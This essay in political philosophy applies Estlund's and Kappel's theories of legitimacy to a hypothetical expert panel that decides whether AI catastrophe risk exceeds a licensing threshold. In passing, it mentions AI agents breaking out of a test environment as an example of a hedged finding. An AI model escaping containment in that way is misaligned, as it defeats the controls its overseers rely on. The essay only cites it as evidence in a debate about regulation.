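Suppose researchers find that a drug helps rats with a version of Parkinson's disease. The claim that it slows Parkinson's disease depends on whether results in rats carry over to people, which competent scientists dispute. The more cautious claim that it slows the disease in rats by four to six weeks depends only on rules that all of them accept, so hedging the claim in this way allows it to support a public decision.

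An AI panel could hedge in the same way, by reporting that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 rather than that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Only the second claim depends on the disputed rule that experts' judgement is good evidence even where they have no record of success. The panel could also report what the risk would be if certain assumptions held. But the licence depends on whether the risk exceeds 1%, and no one can tell that from a conditional estimate without deciding whether the assumptions are true. Ward and Creel acknowledge that hedging can go too far. No government could use a forecast that average temperatures will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

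Badano and Bonotti (2020), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, take their standards for science from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who thought scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all five standards and still disagree because they weigh them differently. Badano and Bonotti say people must also agree that a standard applies to the subject. Many people accept the rules of logical argument but doubt that it can establish anything about the supernatural, so a proof of God's existence cannot justify a law merely because it is carefully argued.

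Badano and Bonotti think it does not matter that most citizens cannot follow climate science, because a person of normal ability could have learned enough to judge whether the scientists had made a gross mistake. This defence would not cover the test results that AI companies keep private, because an outsider could not check those however much they studied.

*Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?* describes a difficulty for all these proposals, which is that theories of public reason tend either to make citizens defer to experts rather uncritically or to let in most factual claims. Kappel's standard risks the first problem and Bellolio's duty the second. Ward and Creel's proposal is a reasonable compromise, but it is more permissive than Estlund's. It could admit an estimate that some competent people reject, as long as the estimate rested on shared standards, whereas Estlund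 would exclude the estimate as a premise if it were unacceptable to even one qualified point of view.

### Any possible objection

Estlund holds that coercion is legitimate only if it has at least one justification to which no qualified objection is possible. A law that meets this requirement could still be illegitimate for some other reason. He applies the full requirement to legitimacy and only a weaker counterpart to authority, so for AI it bears most directly on whether the state may enforce the licence.

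A law can survive qualified objections to one justification if it has at least one other that is not open to such objections. Estlund's example of such a justification is that the law came from a certain procedure. The argument that developers need a licence because the risk exceeds 1% fails as soon as one qualified person puts the risk lower. If the argument is that an acceptable panel found the risk to be above a threshold set by Congress, the sceptical founder has to find fault with the panel, or with the law that made the licence requirement depend on its verdict.

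An objection can succeed even if nobody holds it. Estlund's *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) explains that the test is hypothetical. To decide whether economists' supposed wisdom could justify giving them power, he would ask whether people across the range of reasonable views could accept that justification, not whether anyone had. So whether a panel is acceptable would not be settled by every AI researcher endorsing it or by a petition against it.

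Estlund defends this feature with his "space to change" argument. People's opinions change, and he sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification she accepted at college. A contract for a house can reasonably fix someone's consent at one moment, but a policy that will last for years needs a justification she could still accept after a reasonable change of mind. This concern applies to AI, since one serious incident could make a sceptic worried and several quiet years could do the reverse. The argument is less convincing for views that no citizen is ever likely to adopt, so it seems to support counting only the objections people might come to have, rather than every possible objection.

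The philosopher David Copp proposed a weaker requirement. As Estlund describes it, Copp would count only points of view that some present or future citizen actually holds, and would ask only whether the people who hold them could accept a claim. A careful sceptic might be able to either accept or reject the claim that a panel does better than chance. The panel would then pass Copp's test but fail Estlund's.

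Estlund replies that Copp gives no reason to prefer the weaker version, and doubts that adopting it would change much in his own theory of democracy. It could change a lot for AI, where the evidence is likely to permit both accepting and denying that a panel is accurate. A defender of the panel would have good reason to adopt Copp's version, but would then have to tell the sceptical founder that a claim she reasonably rejects can justify coercing her.

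Estlund also requires little support for an objection. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they would govern more wisely. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) notes that American college graduates were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. Even after correcting for every known bias of this kind, there might be others that nobody yet knows how to detect, and they might do more harm than education does good. He thinks this suspicion is enough to defeat Mill's proposal because nobody has shown it to be unreasonable, though he does not claim that such biases exist.

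Critics including Copp complained that this lets speculation decide the matter. Estlund answers that the suspicion has some basis in the history of education and involves no immoral attitude or irrational belief. He admits that his argument is not conclusive and that a lot depends on it. If he is right, defenders of an AI panel cannot dismiss an objection merely because its author lacks proof.

### Too many objections, or too few

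Some critics think the requirement ignores too many people. Joseph Raz, whose argument Lister discusses, points out that political decisions affect unreasonable people as much as anyone else, so if the state needs other people's agreement, it should need theirs too. Lister replies that unreasonable people keep their votes and their right to speak, and lose only the power to defeat a justification by rejecting it.

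Estlund argues that if every possible objection could block a justification, no law could ever be legitimate, because it is always possible to object to anything. For example, someone who believed that black people were a hostile race from another planet could block the justification for giving them the vote.

Estlund takes more seriously the idea that every actual objection might count. If someone refuses sex, the refusal is final even if the reason for it is foolish or immoral, and Estlund admits that he cannot assume state coercion is different. He doubts that coercion works this way but does not try to prove that it doesn't. This matters for AI rules because, if coercion were like sex in this respect, the sceptical founder could block the licence by refusing, however good the panel was.

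The opposite complaint is that the requirement gives weight to too many objections, since false ones should not count. Estlund considers an argument for compulsory Bible study: Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance, the state should enforce the teaching of such truths, and therefore schools must teach Christianity. If both premises are true, the conclusion is true as well, however many people disagree. An argument for AI licensing could have the same form:

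1. The risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 1%.
2. The state may require a licence for any technology whose risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%.
3. Therefore, the state may require a licence for AI.

Estlund would grant the worried founder's first premise for the sake of argument and challenge the second. In the Bible case, he suggests that the state may not enforce a truth just because it is true if qualified people cannot accept it. He does not claim to have proved this, but he argues that people who care about truth should also care about the truth about when coercion is legitimate. That truth may be that some objections can make coercion illegitimate even though they are mistaken.

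Most readers will find it easy to reject the second premise of the Bible argument. The AI version is harder to reject because the stakes are higher than in teaching a false religion at school. If AI really were about to kill everyone, many people would think a government could stop it without satisfying every reasonable doubter. But an exception for real emergencies is hard to apply, because everyone who expects a catastrophe believes the emergency is real. The worried founder would claim the exception, and so would a sect that expected vaccines to end the world. Officials would still need a procedure to tell them apart.

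### The requirement applied to itself

Estlund's requirement applies to every claim used in a political justification, including itself, so it must be acceptable to everyone it counts as qualified. If it counted only redheads as qualified, it would fail its own test, because many redheads would deny that redheads should have a veto over politics. Estlund concludes that the qualified must form what he calls an insular group, whose members accept a veto for every member and for no one else.

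Insularity alone cannot identify the right group. The members of a small religious sect might all agree that only they should have a veto, and they would pass the test as easily as reasonable citizens do. Estlund therefore says that a defender of the acceptability requirement must claim that its account of who qualifies is true, as well as acceptable to those who qualify. He then makes accepting that account a condition of being qualified, which guarantees that no qualified person rejects it.

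Copp called this ad hoc and asked why his own point of view should stop counting just because he rejected Estlund's principle. Estlund replied with the example of Mary, who holds decent views on most subjects but believes that nobody who is mistaken about anything deserves a justification. It seems right to disqualify her because of her view of who else qualifies. Estlund argues that such views are as central to political justification as views about racial and sexual equality, so people have to get them right. Mary's example shows that some views about who qualifies can disqualify a person, but not that every error on the subject should. Copp's error, if he made one, is much less serious than hers.

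Lister thinks Estlund's solution removes the test. Whether everyone who believes in equality also accepts the requirement is an open question, but everyone who accepts the correct account of who qualifies accepts that account by definition. To this extent, Lister argues, the requirement is dogmatic, a result Estlund had wanted to avoid.

Lister also doubts that qualified people would agree on where to draw the line. Suppose the line depended on people's estimates of AI risk, and everyone from 0.01% to 50% was qualified. Someone at 49% would have to accept someone at 0.01% as qualified, who thinks the danger is thousands of times smaller, but reject someone at 51%. It is hard to imagine anyone sincerely holding both views. Lister's argument is about political doctrines in general, but it applies especially strongly to disqualifying people by their estimates.

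Lister also raises the problem of what should happen when no justification satisfies everyone. Estlund's default is that nobody has the disputed power. This favours the sceptical founder, because a successful objection to the panel leaves her free of the licence. The worried founder may have equally good objections, but if they succeed, he gets the same result as if the panel had declared AI safe.

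The worried founder could reply that the default is not really inaction, because the state already uses force on one side of the dispute when it sends the police to stop people from sabotaging data centres. Lister makes a similar point about property. The state uses force whether it redistributes wealth or protects it, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about which option counts as doing nothing. This weakens the sceptical founder's claim to win by default, but it does not entitle the worried founder to impose his view either.

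### Objectors to an AI panel

Estlund offers no general theory of which points of view qualify. Enoch (2009) criticised this in *On Estlund's "Democratic Authority"*. By Estlund's account, Enoch objected that the requirement has little positive argument behind it and that its boundaries are "terribly ad hoc". Estlund concedes that his positive argument is short, consisting mainly of Rawls's idea that religious toleration should extend to other reasonable convictions. On the boundaries, he replies that people can recognise qualified and disqualified views without a general theory, just as they can recognise particular examples of good consequences without a complete theory of the good.

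Without a general theory, anyone deciding whose objections can block an AI panel has to reason from Estlund's examples, and the conclusions are only plausible.

Estlund disqualifies people who deny racial or sexual equality, and people who, like Mary, think that those who are mistaken deserve no justification. When he defends the suspicion about educated voters, he points out that it reflects no "fundamentally immoral attitudes" and no irrational view of nature or society. Error alone does not disqualify someone, so a qualified person may be wrong about whether God exists or whether the mind is physical.

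An estimate of AI risk resembles those beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or at 60% may be badly wrong without thinking any less of other people or of their right to a justification. If the panel's defenders could disqualify everyone whose estimate fell below the threshold, everyone left would accept the panel's verdict, but only because they already agreed with it.

Some factual beliefs, such as the belief that AI companies do not exist, may be irrational enough to disqualify a person, but few real disputes are so clear. *Should liberal communities respect bad believers?* observes that even some people who doubt central findings of climate science cannot simply be called irrational. It would be much harder to call a low estimate of AI risk irrational when a Turing Award winner shares it, or a high one when it comes from a senior researcher at an AI company.

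A machine-learning researcher who finds the arguments for catastrophe too speculative is therefore plausibly qualified. Her objection defeats any justification that includes the premise that the risk exceeds 1%. It does not defeat the panel, because the panel's members might agree with her and report a low risk. To block the panel, she would also have to claim that nobody can do better than chance on such thin evidence. Given how little support Estlund demanded for the suspicion about educated voters, this claim probably counts unless the panel's defenders can produce evidence that the panel is accurate.

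A statistician might object instead that one-off events have no probabilities. On the frequentist view, which many statisticians have held, a probability describes how often something happens over many repetitions, and this century will happen only once. He accepts probability theory but denies that it applies here, much as some people accept logic but doubt that it can prove anything about the supernatural. He is plausibly qualified, and his objection rules out an estimate of 0.1% as well as one of 10%. It would block a panel that had to state its verdict as a probability. It would not apply to a panel that reported whether a company could reliably shut down its own models, but Congress would then need a threshold that was not a percentage.

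If a firm objects to a licence only because compliance would be expensive, whether the objection can block the procedure depends on what the firm means. If it argues that the licence would burden society more than the risk justifies, it raises a concern that anyone might share. If it means only that its own profits would fall, and it would happily see its competitors regulated, the objection is plausibly disqualified, because the firm asks others to bear a danger for its benefit and offers them no reason they could accept. Estlund draws a related distinction about voting. He claims no epistemic value for a process in which each person asks what is best for himself rather than what is just for the community.

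In practice, the firm would probably hire the machine-learning researcher to make her objection on its behalf. The firm's motive would not discredit the argument, because any possible qualified objection counts and an honest person could hold this one. The firm's money is a good reason to check the researcher's evidence carefully, as the tobacco industry's history shows, but the panel's defenders would still have to answer her objection.

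The easiest person to disqualify is someone who would welcome human extinction and opposes the panel because it might prevent extinction. He is willing to let everyone else die for an outcome they have not chosen, which is at least as bad as wanting to rule them. But Estlund discounts only the objections that depend on a disqualified point of view. If the same man noticed an arithmetical error in the panel's report, his objection would count, because a person with decent values could make it too. Not everyone with unusual views about humanity's future is disqualified, either. Someone who hopes that people will freely choose to have fewer children until no one is left does not want to impose anything on anyone.

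The last objector is certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and rejects any procedure that might lead to a different verdict. This disqualifies him because it offers people who disagree no justification except that he is right. In this he is close to Mary. He could become qualified without lowering his estimate by arguing, for example, that a false all-clear is so much worse than a needless licence that the panel should require stronger evidence before it declares AI safe. A sceptic could reasonably dispute how much stronger the evidence should be, but she could not dismiss the argument as mere certainty. Her own objection would fail for the same reason as his if she rejected every procedure that might lead to a verdict that AI is dangerous.

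## Why disagreement can return at the level of the procedure

A reasonable person might accept an AI panel in January, read its verdict in June and decide that someone had rigged the panel. Her complaint would be about the procedure, as Estlund thinks it must be, but she would be making it because she disagreed about the risk. If everyone on the losing side can reasonably do the same, justifying the process has little advantage over justifying the verdict.

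Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, illustrates this difficulty by imagining a country with two large groups, the Affirmers, who firmly believe some factual claim, and the Deniers, who firmly reject it. They share the same values and would agree about policy if they agreed about the fact. They have argued for a long time and exchanged their evidence, but neither side has changed its mind. Each has a theory of how the other can seem rational and still be badly wrong.

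Some philosophers would say that the stalemate is itself evidence that should make both groups less sure of their views. Kappel sets this objection aside and assumes that people with different background beliefs can trust different authorities and read the same evidence differently without any mistake in reasoning.

Kappel's own examples are climate change and genetically modified crops. In a 2010 survey, 59% of people in the European Union disagreed that genetically modified food was safe for their health and their family's, although Kappel says that no regulator or scientific study had documented such a risk. He does not discuss AI, but the two founders fit his case well if the disputed claim is that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century exceeds 1%. The worried founder thinks that people whose fortunes depend on AI easily overlook its dangers. The sceptical founder thinks that people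 who already fear AI go to work on AI safety and then cite one another. Each can therefore explain away the views of the other side's experts as well as those of the other founder.

### Kappel's five requirements

Kappel thinks the point of legitimacy is to reconcile people who disagree about what is right. He uses the word more broadly than for the permission to enforce a rule, because he thinks a legitimate decision also gives people a reason to comply. To do this job, he argues, legitimacy has to meet five requirements:

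- **Distinctness.** Being legitimate must differ from being right, so that the sceptical founder can call a licence both legitimate and mistaken.
- **Determinateness.** If officials have framed a decision properly and the political system works, at least one option must be legitimate.
- **Accessibility.** People must be able to identify the legitimate options and agree that they have done so.
- **Non-arbitrariness.** If there is a correct decision independent of the procedure, some of what makes a decision legitimate must also make it more likely to be correct. Kappel takes this idea from Estlund.
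- **Reason-giving.** A legitimate decision must give people some moral reason to comply, though other reasons may outweigh it.

He calls a policy correct if both groups would rank it highest once they believed the truth about the disputed fact. He then considers eight things that might make a policy legitimate, and finds that each fails at least one requirement in some realistic cases.

| Possible source of legitimacy | The legitimate policy is the one that | Requirement it fails |
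|---|---|---|
| Truth | both groups would choose if they believed the truth | Distinctness and accessibility |
| Full rationality | both would choose if their beliefs were fully rational | Accessibility or determinateness |
| Reasonableness | both would choose if their beliefs were reasonable | Determinateness |
| Convergence | ranks highest among the options both can support | Determinateness |
| Common ground | looks best on the factual beliefs both groups share | Non-arbitrariness |
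| Majority voting | looks best on the factual assumption that wins a vote | Non-arbitrariness and accessibility |
| Delegation to experts | looks best on the factual assumption experts recommend | Accessibility |
| Delegation to policy makers | elected politicians adopt, using whatever facts they see fit | Non-arbitrariness |

Requiring beliefs about AI risk to be fully rational does not resolve the disagreement. If the evidence supports exactly one estimate, each founder will think it is theirs. If it supports several, 10% and 0.1% may both be fully rational, even though they support opposite policies. Requiring only reasonable beliefs, meaning those formed sincerely and carefully, makes it easier to agree on whose beliefs qualify, but more estimates also qualify.

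Convergence depends on a second choice that both sides can tolerate. In Kappel's example, he wants to spend the summer in Denmark and his wife prefers Poland, but both rank Italy second. A law requiring AI companies to report accidents might be the founders' shared second choice, though the worried founder would probably think it far too weak. If Congress can only pass or reject the licence, the founders have no shared second choice.

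Under the common-ground approach, the founders would set aside every claim they dispute and choose the best policy given what they agree on. Rawls's restriction to uncontroversial science is similar, as is Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Kappel objects that this approach ignores the disputed fact on which the correct policy depends, so the result is at best loosely connected to the truth. He also doubts that people who expect a disaster would see any reason to comply with a policy chosen by ignoring it.

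### Voting, experts and politicians

People could vote on which factual assumption the law should use, even though a vote can't settle the fact itself. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority voting can be very accurate when voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

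Kappel expects the losing side to believe the voters were worse than chance. The sceptical founder could blame a lost national vote on decades of films about killer robots, and the worried founder could blame a loss on industry advertising. Either could add that millions of people who get their opinions from the same few sources are not judging independently.

The usual remedy is to delegate the question to experts. Kappel accepts that this works when both sides recognise the same experts, but he argues that the Affirmers and Deniers cannot do so, because they could not then rationally go on disagreeing. The worried founder would nominate Christiano and Hubinger to an AI panel, while the sceptical founder would nominate LeCun and Jordan. If the panel were evenly split, whoever chose its chair might determine the decision.

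During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed lockdowns while the evidence was changing quickly and experts disagreed sharply about which measures worked. In *Does public justification face an ‘expert problem’?*, the political theorist Andrew Reid asks how laypeople could have known which experts to trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had advised laypeople to judge experts by their credentials, their honesty and how far they agree with one another. Reid thinks this advice works better for climate change than for the pandemic, because climate experts have reached a fairly clear consensus on some points after long scrutiny.

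During the pandemic there was no stable consensus, so people had to rely more on credentials, and it was unclear which credentials counted. Any cut-off, such as a science degree, looked arbitrary. Models of the pandemic also relied on assumptions about how people would respond to new rules, so the knowledge of social scientists and people with frontline experience was relevant too. Reid considers letting laypeople question experts directly, but worries that if public justification demanded this much effort, it would exclude many people who reason perfectly well.

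AI risk is more like the pandemic than like climate change. Any estimate depends on how companies and governments will behave as well as on how the models work, and a new system can make an assessment out of date within months. AI risk is harder to assess in one respect, because epidemiologists could check their forecasts against infection counts a few weeks later.

Kappel's remaining procedure leaves the facts to elected politicians, who may appoint whichever experts they like. Voters can remove politicians who ignore the evidence, but nobody could call their policy illegitimate for that reason. Kappel thinks many democracies already work roughly like this. The procedure would at least produce a decision about AI, since Congress can always vote. But the losing founder would see no reason to comply with a law that seemed to rest on an irresponsible view of the facts. Kappel suggests that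 people who defend this arrangement have given up the idea that a correct answer exists independently of the procedure. Giving that up is as hard to accept for AI risk as it was in Peter's theory.

Estlund's standard is easier to meet than Kappel's in one way. Kappel wants people to be able to agree on which options are legitimate, whereas Estlund asks whether every qualified point of view could accept the justification. Under Estlund's standard, a founder's objection to the panel would count if it rested on rational doubts but not if it came from stubbornness, because the standard includes every possible qualified objection and only those.

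### How a verdict can lower trust in the panel

People often think worse of a procedure after losing. Some of that is resentment, but a rational person can also lose trust in a panel because of its verdict. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone telling you that the Earth is flat. You may think it slightly more likely that it is, but you will also think that person less reliable, because you are judging the source by how well its report fits what you already believe.

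The earlier calculation assumed that both founders trusted the panel to be right 80% of the time. Suppose the sceptical founder is only 90% sure that the panel is this reliable, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is tilted and would answer "exceeds" whatever the evidence. She still gives a 5% chance that the risk exceeds the threshold. The panel then announces "exceeds".

By her reckoning, a sound panel had a 23% chance of giving that answer (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), while a tilted panel was certain to give it. Her confidence that the panel is sound should therefore become:

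(0.9 × 0.23) ÷ (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.67

Her confidence has dropped from 90% to 67%, although she has learned nothing about the panel except its answer. If she had started at 50%, it would have dropped to 19%.

The worried founder may start with the same 90% confidence and the same suspicion. But he is 95% sure that the risk exceeds the threshold, so he thinks a sound panel had a 77% chance of answering "exceeds". The verdict therefore changes his trust much less.

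| Confidence that the panel is sound, before the verdict | Sceptical founder, after "exceeds" | Worried founder, after "exceeds" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 67% | 87% |
| 50% | 19% | 44% |

In the middle row, the founders agreed about the panel before it reported but were 20 points apart afterwards. A second, independent assessment that also returned "exceeds" would widen the gap, leaving her at 39% and him at 85%. If they had instead suspected the panel of always answering "below", and it had answered "below", he would have lost trust instead of her.

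In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) give the general rule that trust in a source rises after a report only if the report was more likely under the method the source claims to use than under the alternative the listener has in mind. One of their alternatives is a sender who claims to report honestly but always sends the same message, which is what the sceptical founder suspects of the panel. They show that someone who updates this way still follows the ordinary rules of probability, so her loss of trust is not a mistake.

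In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) argue that people often disagree about both facts and experts because they make an error called pre-screening. They use an expert's claims to judge the expert's credibility, then use that judgement to decide how much weight to give the same claims.

If the sceptical founder did this, she would lower her trust in the panel to 67% and then treat its verdict as though she had never trusted it more than that. She would put the chance that the risk exceeds the threshold at 9%, when the correct calculation gives 13%. In Hsiaw and Cheng's model, two people who make this error can disagree merely because they encountered the same experts in a different order.

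Strong evidence that the panel is sound would prevent most of the damage. Given her 5% estimate, the sceptical founder needs to be more than 81% confident that the panel is sound before an "exceeds" verdict to still think it more likely sound than tilted afterwards. If the evidence makes her 99% confident beforehand, the verdict lowers her confidence to 96%.

The panel's defenders should fix the evidence about the panel's reliability before anyone knows the verdict. The order in which a person receives the evidence doesn't change the arithmetic, but it affects which evidence others choose to show her. Once the verdict is out, its supporters can pick the tests the panel passed and its opponents can pick the ones it failed. Neither side can do that if they agreed beforehand on the tests and how to score them.

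### Agreeing to the procedure in advance

The founders could commit to the panel before it reports, as the two heirs committed to an appraiser. Roger Cooke asks for a similar commitment. He developed a leading form of structured expert judgment, a formal method for eliciting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates.

When the sceptical founder accepted the panel, she was 90% confident that it was not tilted. She could already work out that it had about a 31% chance of answering "exceeds", which would lower her confidence to 67%. It had about a 69% chance of answering "below", which would prove to her that it was not tilted and raise her confidence to 100%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is 90%. She had allowed for her later doubts when she agreed, so they are no reason to think that agreeing was a mistake.

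The founders could therefore require a loser who wants to be released to produce evidence about the panel other than its verdict, such as proof of a secret payment to a panel member. Courts do something similar, since losing a case is not normally enough to show that the judge was biased.

Estlund might object to holding her to the agreement. His "space to change" argument says that a justification someone once accepted is not enough after they reasonably change their mind. But here her opinion has changed only in the way she predicted. If she later came across new research on how such panels fail, his argument would apply, and the panel's defenders would owe her a justification she could accept then.

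Getting her to agree in the first place may be harder. She thinks a sound panel is right 80% of the time and a tilted one only 5% of the time. She should therefore expect the panel to beat a coin toss only if she is more than 60% sure that it is sound. If she is 50% sure, she would expect it to be right 42.5% of the time and would have good reason to refuse. The worried founder thinks a tilted panel would be right 95% of the time. If he is also 50% sure that the panel is sound, he would expect it to be right 87.5% of the time and might honestly fail to see her objection. Their disagreement about the risk affects their opinions of the panel before it has met.

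An early agreement on a procedure also achieves little if people can guess the verdict, as they could if they knew that seven of a panel's nine members had publicly called AI an existential threat. The founders would therefore have to commit to rules for choosing the members before anyone knew the names. Because evidence on AI changes as fast as evidence did in the pandemic, they would also need to settle when the panel must reopen a question, or the losing side could demand a new assessment after every new model.

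Most people under an AI law will never have made such a commitment, including anyone who starts a company after the panel has reported. A defender would have to argue, using Estlund's idea of normative consent, that they would have been wrong to refuse. That is hard to claim about someone who, when the panel began its work, had no good evidence that it was sound.

### Imperfect procedures and the option of no rule

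Kappel suggests that governments might still have legitimacy when people disagree about facts, because different sources of legitimacy might work for different disputes. He calls this position disjunctivism. The founders might both trust the same security engineers to judge whether a model can break out of a test environment, and leave it to Congress to decide how much paperwork a licence may involve. But Kappel notes that two sources may give conflicting answers to the same question, and that there may be no source that works for the deepest disagreements. Disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe this century looks like one of these, and the licence depends on that chance.

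Kappel also considers ranking the imperfect candidates by how well they meet the five requirements and using the best one. Someone then has to decide how much each requirement counts. Common ground is fairly easy to agree on but may lead to policies far from the truth, whereas a panel may be more accurate but harder to agree on. The worried founder would probably put accuracy first, because he thinks a mistake could kill everyone. The sceptical founder might put agreement first, especially since the founders' common ground does not include the claim that AI is dangerous. They would then repeat their argument about the risk when they tried to rank the procedures.

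A third suggestion is to count legitimacy strongly in a policy's favour without requiring it of every policy. If every policy had to be legitimate and none could be, a government could adopt no policy at all, which Kappel considers absurd. Where nothing confers legitimacy, he would let governments choose on other grounds, such as expected benefits, rights or fairness. Expected benefits are little help in deciding on the licence, because calculating them requires an estimate of the risk. Rights and fairness might help more, but both founders can appeal to them, she to her freedom to build and he to his safety.

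The sceptical founder might conclude that, if every procedure has failed, the government should leave developers alone. Kappel assumes for the sake of his argument that inaction needs as much justification as action, and he doubts that inaction is usually a realistic option. For example, if Europe loosened its restrictions on genetically modified crops, it would replace one set of coercive rules with another. Reid similarly argues that if public justification had ruled out every coercive measure against COVID-19, it would have ruled out any effective response and risked severe harm. The sceptical founder can fairly reply that COVID-19 was already killing people, but if she rejects the panel, she still has to say what should replace it.

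The founders could compare the options by how often they expect each one to produce the right legal answer about whether the risk is below the threshold. Having no rule is equivalent to assuming that the risk is below it.

| | Sceptical founder expects it to be right | Worried founder expects it to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, if both are 90% sure it is sound | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| Panel, if both are 50% sure it is sound | 42.5% | 87.5% |
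| No rule | 95% | 5% |
| Licence with no assessment | 5% | 95% |

If both founders are 90% sure that the panel is sound, it is still the only option that both expect to beat a coin toss. If they are only 50% sure, no option meets that test. The panel's defenders cannot then justify it by arguing that the alternatives are worse, because the sceptical founder expects to do better with no rule.

The figures also give equal weight to both kinds of error, which the worried founder would not accept. If he persuaded the panel to require stronger evidence before answering "below", the sceptical founder would want to know whether he had made the panel more cautious or biased it.

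## Whether an AI risk assessment can be shown to do better than chance

Nobody has measured the accuracy of any group that assesses the risk of an AI catastrophe, so there is no measured figure to replace the 80% in the founders' calculations. Estlund's theory requires much less than 80%, but a panel's defenders can't show even that it beats chance without saying what it would mean for the panel to be right.

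### What a correct verdict would be

Suppose a panel estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe this century and none occurs. The estimate may still have been right. A safe century is only slight evidence for the sceptical founder, who put the risk at 0.1%, over the worried founder, who put it at 10%. An observer who had given the two estimates equal credence would now give the sceptical founder's 53% and the worried founder's 47%. A catastrophe would favour the worried founder's estimate by 100 to 1, but it would come too late to help anyone choose a panel.

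Forecasters avoid this problem by judging many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events she calls 10% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Formal methods of expert judgement use calibration, but good calibration does not show that any particular forecast is well informed. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything that distinguishes one day from another.

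The licensing law depends on a finding about whether the risk exceeds 1%. In their calculations, the founders counted a finding as correct if a proper reading of the available evidence would put the risk on the same side of the threshold. By this definition, a panel can be right whatever happens later, and the correct answer does not depend on the procedure, as Estlund requires. But nobody can look up the answer, and each founder is confident that a proper reading would support their own estimate.

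Outsiders can instead check whether the panel counted the same evidence twice, or multiplied probabilities as if they were independent when they were not. A panel that avoids such errors is more likely to be accurate. But the founders reached 10% and 0.1% by the same valid multiplication, so valid reasoning alone cannot show whether the risk is above or below 1%. The panel's defenders have to use its calibration and its reasoning as indirect evidence that its finding about the threshold is correct.

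### What counts as chance

If a panel must answer either "exceeds 1%" or "below 1%", a coin toss would be right half the time. If Congress asked it to choose among "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%", a random choice would be right only a third of the time. Estlund calls this the disjunction problem. People can split or merge most political options, which changes the score that counts as chance without changing what anybody knows. He accepts defining chance as the score of a random device choosing among the options as presented, but he rejects the assumption that people must do at least that well. A blind man who has felt only an elephant's leg might sensibly deny that the animal is an elephant, since it could be many other things, and he would then do worse than a coin toss.

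Estlund also weights decisions by their importance, so good performance on the gravest matters can make up for poor performance elsewhere. This would answer the worried founder's complaint that a false all-clear should count for more than a needless licence, but the founders would then have to agree on how much more, and that choice could settle the policy before the panel met. If a false all-clear counted 100 times as much, even the sceptical founder, who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the risk exceeds the threshold, would expect a permanent licence to do better than a panel that was right 80% of the time.

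### Why more experts do not guarantee accuracy

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority of a large panel will almost always be right if its members judge independently and each does better than chance. Estlund denies that defenders of democracy can rely on this theorem, and most of his reasons apply to AI risk panels too.

Estlund's main reason is that nobody is entitled to assume individuals beat chance. People have systematic views, and a bad system can make them wrong far more often than a coin flip would be. He points out that Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote against each other on many issues, and the two parties cannot both be better than chance on those votes. Two camps of AI researchers who gave opposite answers about the 1% threshold could not both beat chance either, and adding more members of the mistaken camp to a panel would make it more likely to be wrong.

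The theorem is also less impressive with more than two options. If 1,001 voters each have a 34% chance of choosing the best of three options and a 33% chance of choosing each of the others, the best option wins less than half the time.

Independence is another condition, though Estlund does not rely on it. He notes that voters who follow the same pundit can still be statistically independent if they are good enough at knowing when to ignore him. Shared error is a more serious worry for AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object that averaging many forecasters' estimates does not remove a bias that most of them have.

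An invented example shows how much this matters. If 101 experts are each right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the whole field relies on a mistaken assumption. Each expert is right 80% of the time if the assumption is sound and 20% of the time if it is mistaken, which still averages 62%. The majority will then be right only about 70% of the time, and adding another thousand experts would not improve that figure.

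Estlund puts his hopes in discussion rather than voting. Blind men who each touch part of an elephant could work out what it is by telling one another what they feel, whereas a vote would only count their separate mistakes. A panel assessing AI risk might benefit in the same way if a security engineer, an economist and someone who trains models each knew something the others did not. Estlund admits that groupthink and polarisation can undo the benefit.

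### Gaus's objection

Even for democracy, there is little evidence of accuracy. Gaus (2011), in *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, examined Estlund's claim that, of the generally acceptable ways to find the truth, democracy is the best. He asked which truths the claim covers, how anyone could test it and what mechanism would make it true. He found Estlund's considerations suggestive but not convincing.

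Estlund concedes that he says little to show that democracies tend to decide well. He compares his theory to early Darwinism, which was promising even though Darwin had no good evidence for any particular account of how parents pass on their traits. He adds that a theory's promise is no reason to believe a premise it needs but hasn't established.

Gaus's question about scope would be easier to answer for an AI panel, because the panel would deal with one factual subject and not with justice in general. But a new panel would be harder to test, because it would have no history for its defenders to cite. When a critic suggested that majorities might share damaging biases, Estlund could reply that women, black people and other oppressed groups have often made progress through majority rule. He still said he was not sure whether people could reasonably doubt that democracy beats a random choice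 of laws.

Estlund also distinguishes two things a test might measure. On the reliability approach, which he develops in his book, a system's legitimacy depends on how often its own decisions are right. On the tendency approach, it depends on how many right decisions the system brings about, including decisions made by a later system it helps create. He imagines courts that treat defendants very unjustly but build lasting support for more reliable courts. He does not think either approach is obviously better.

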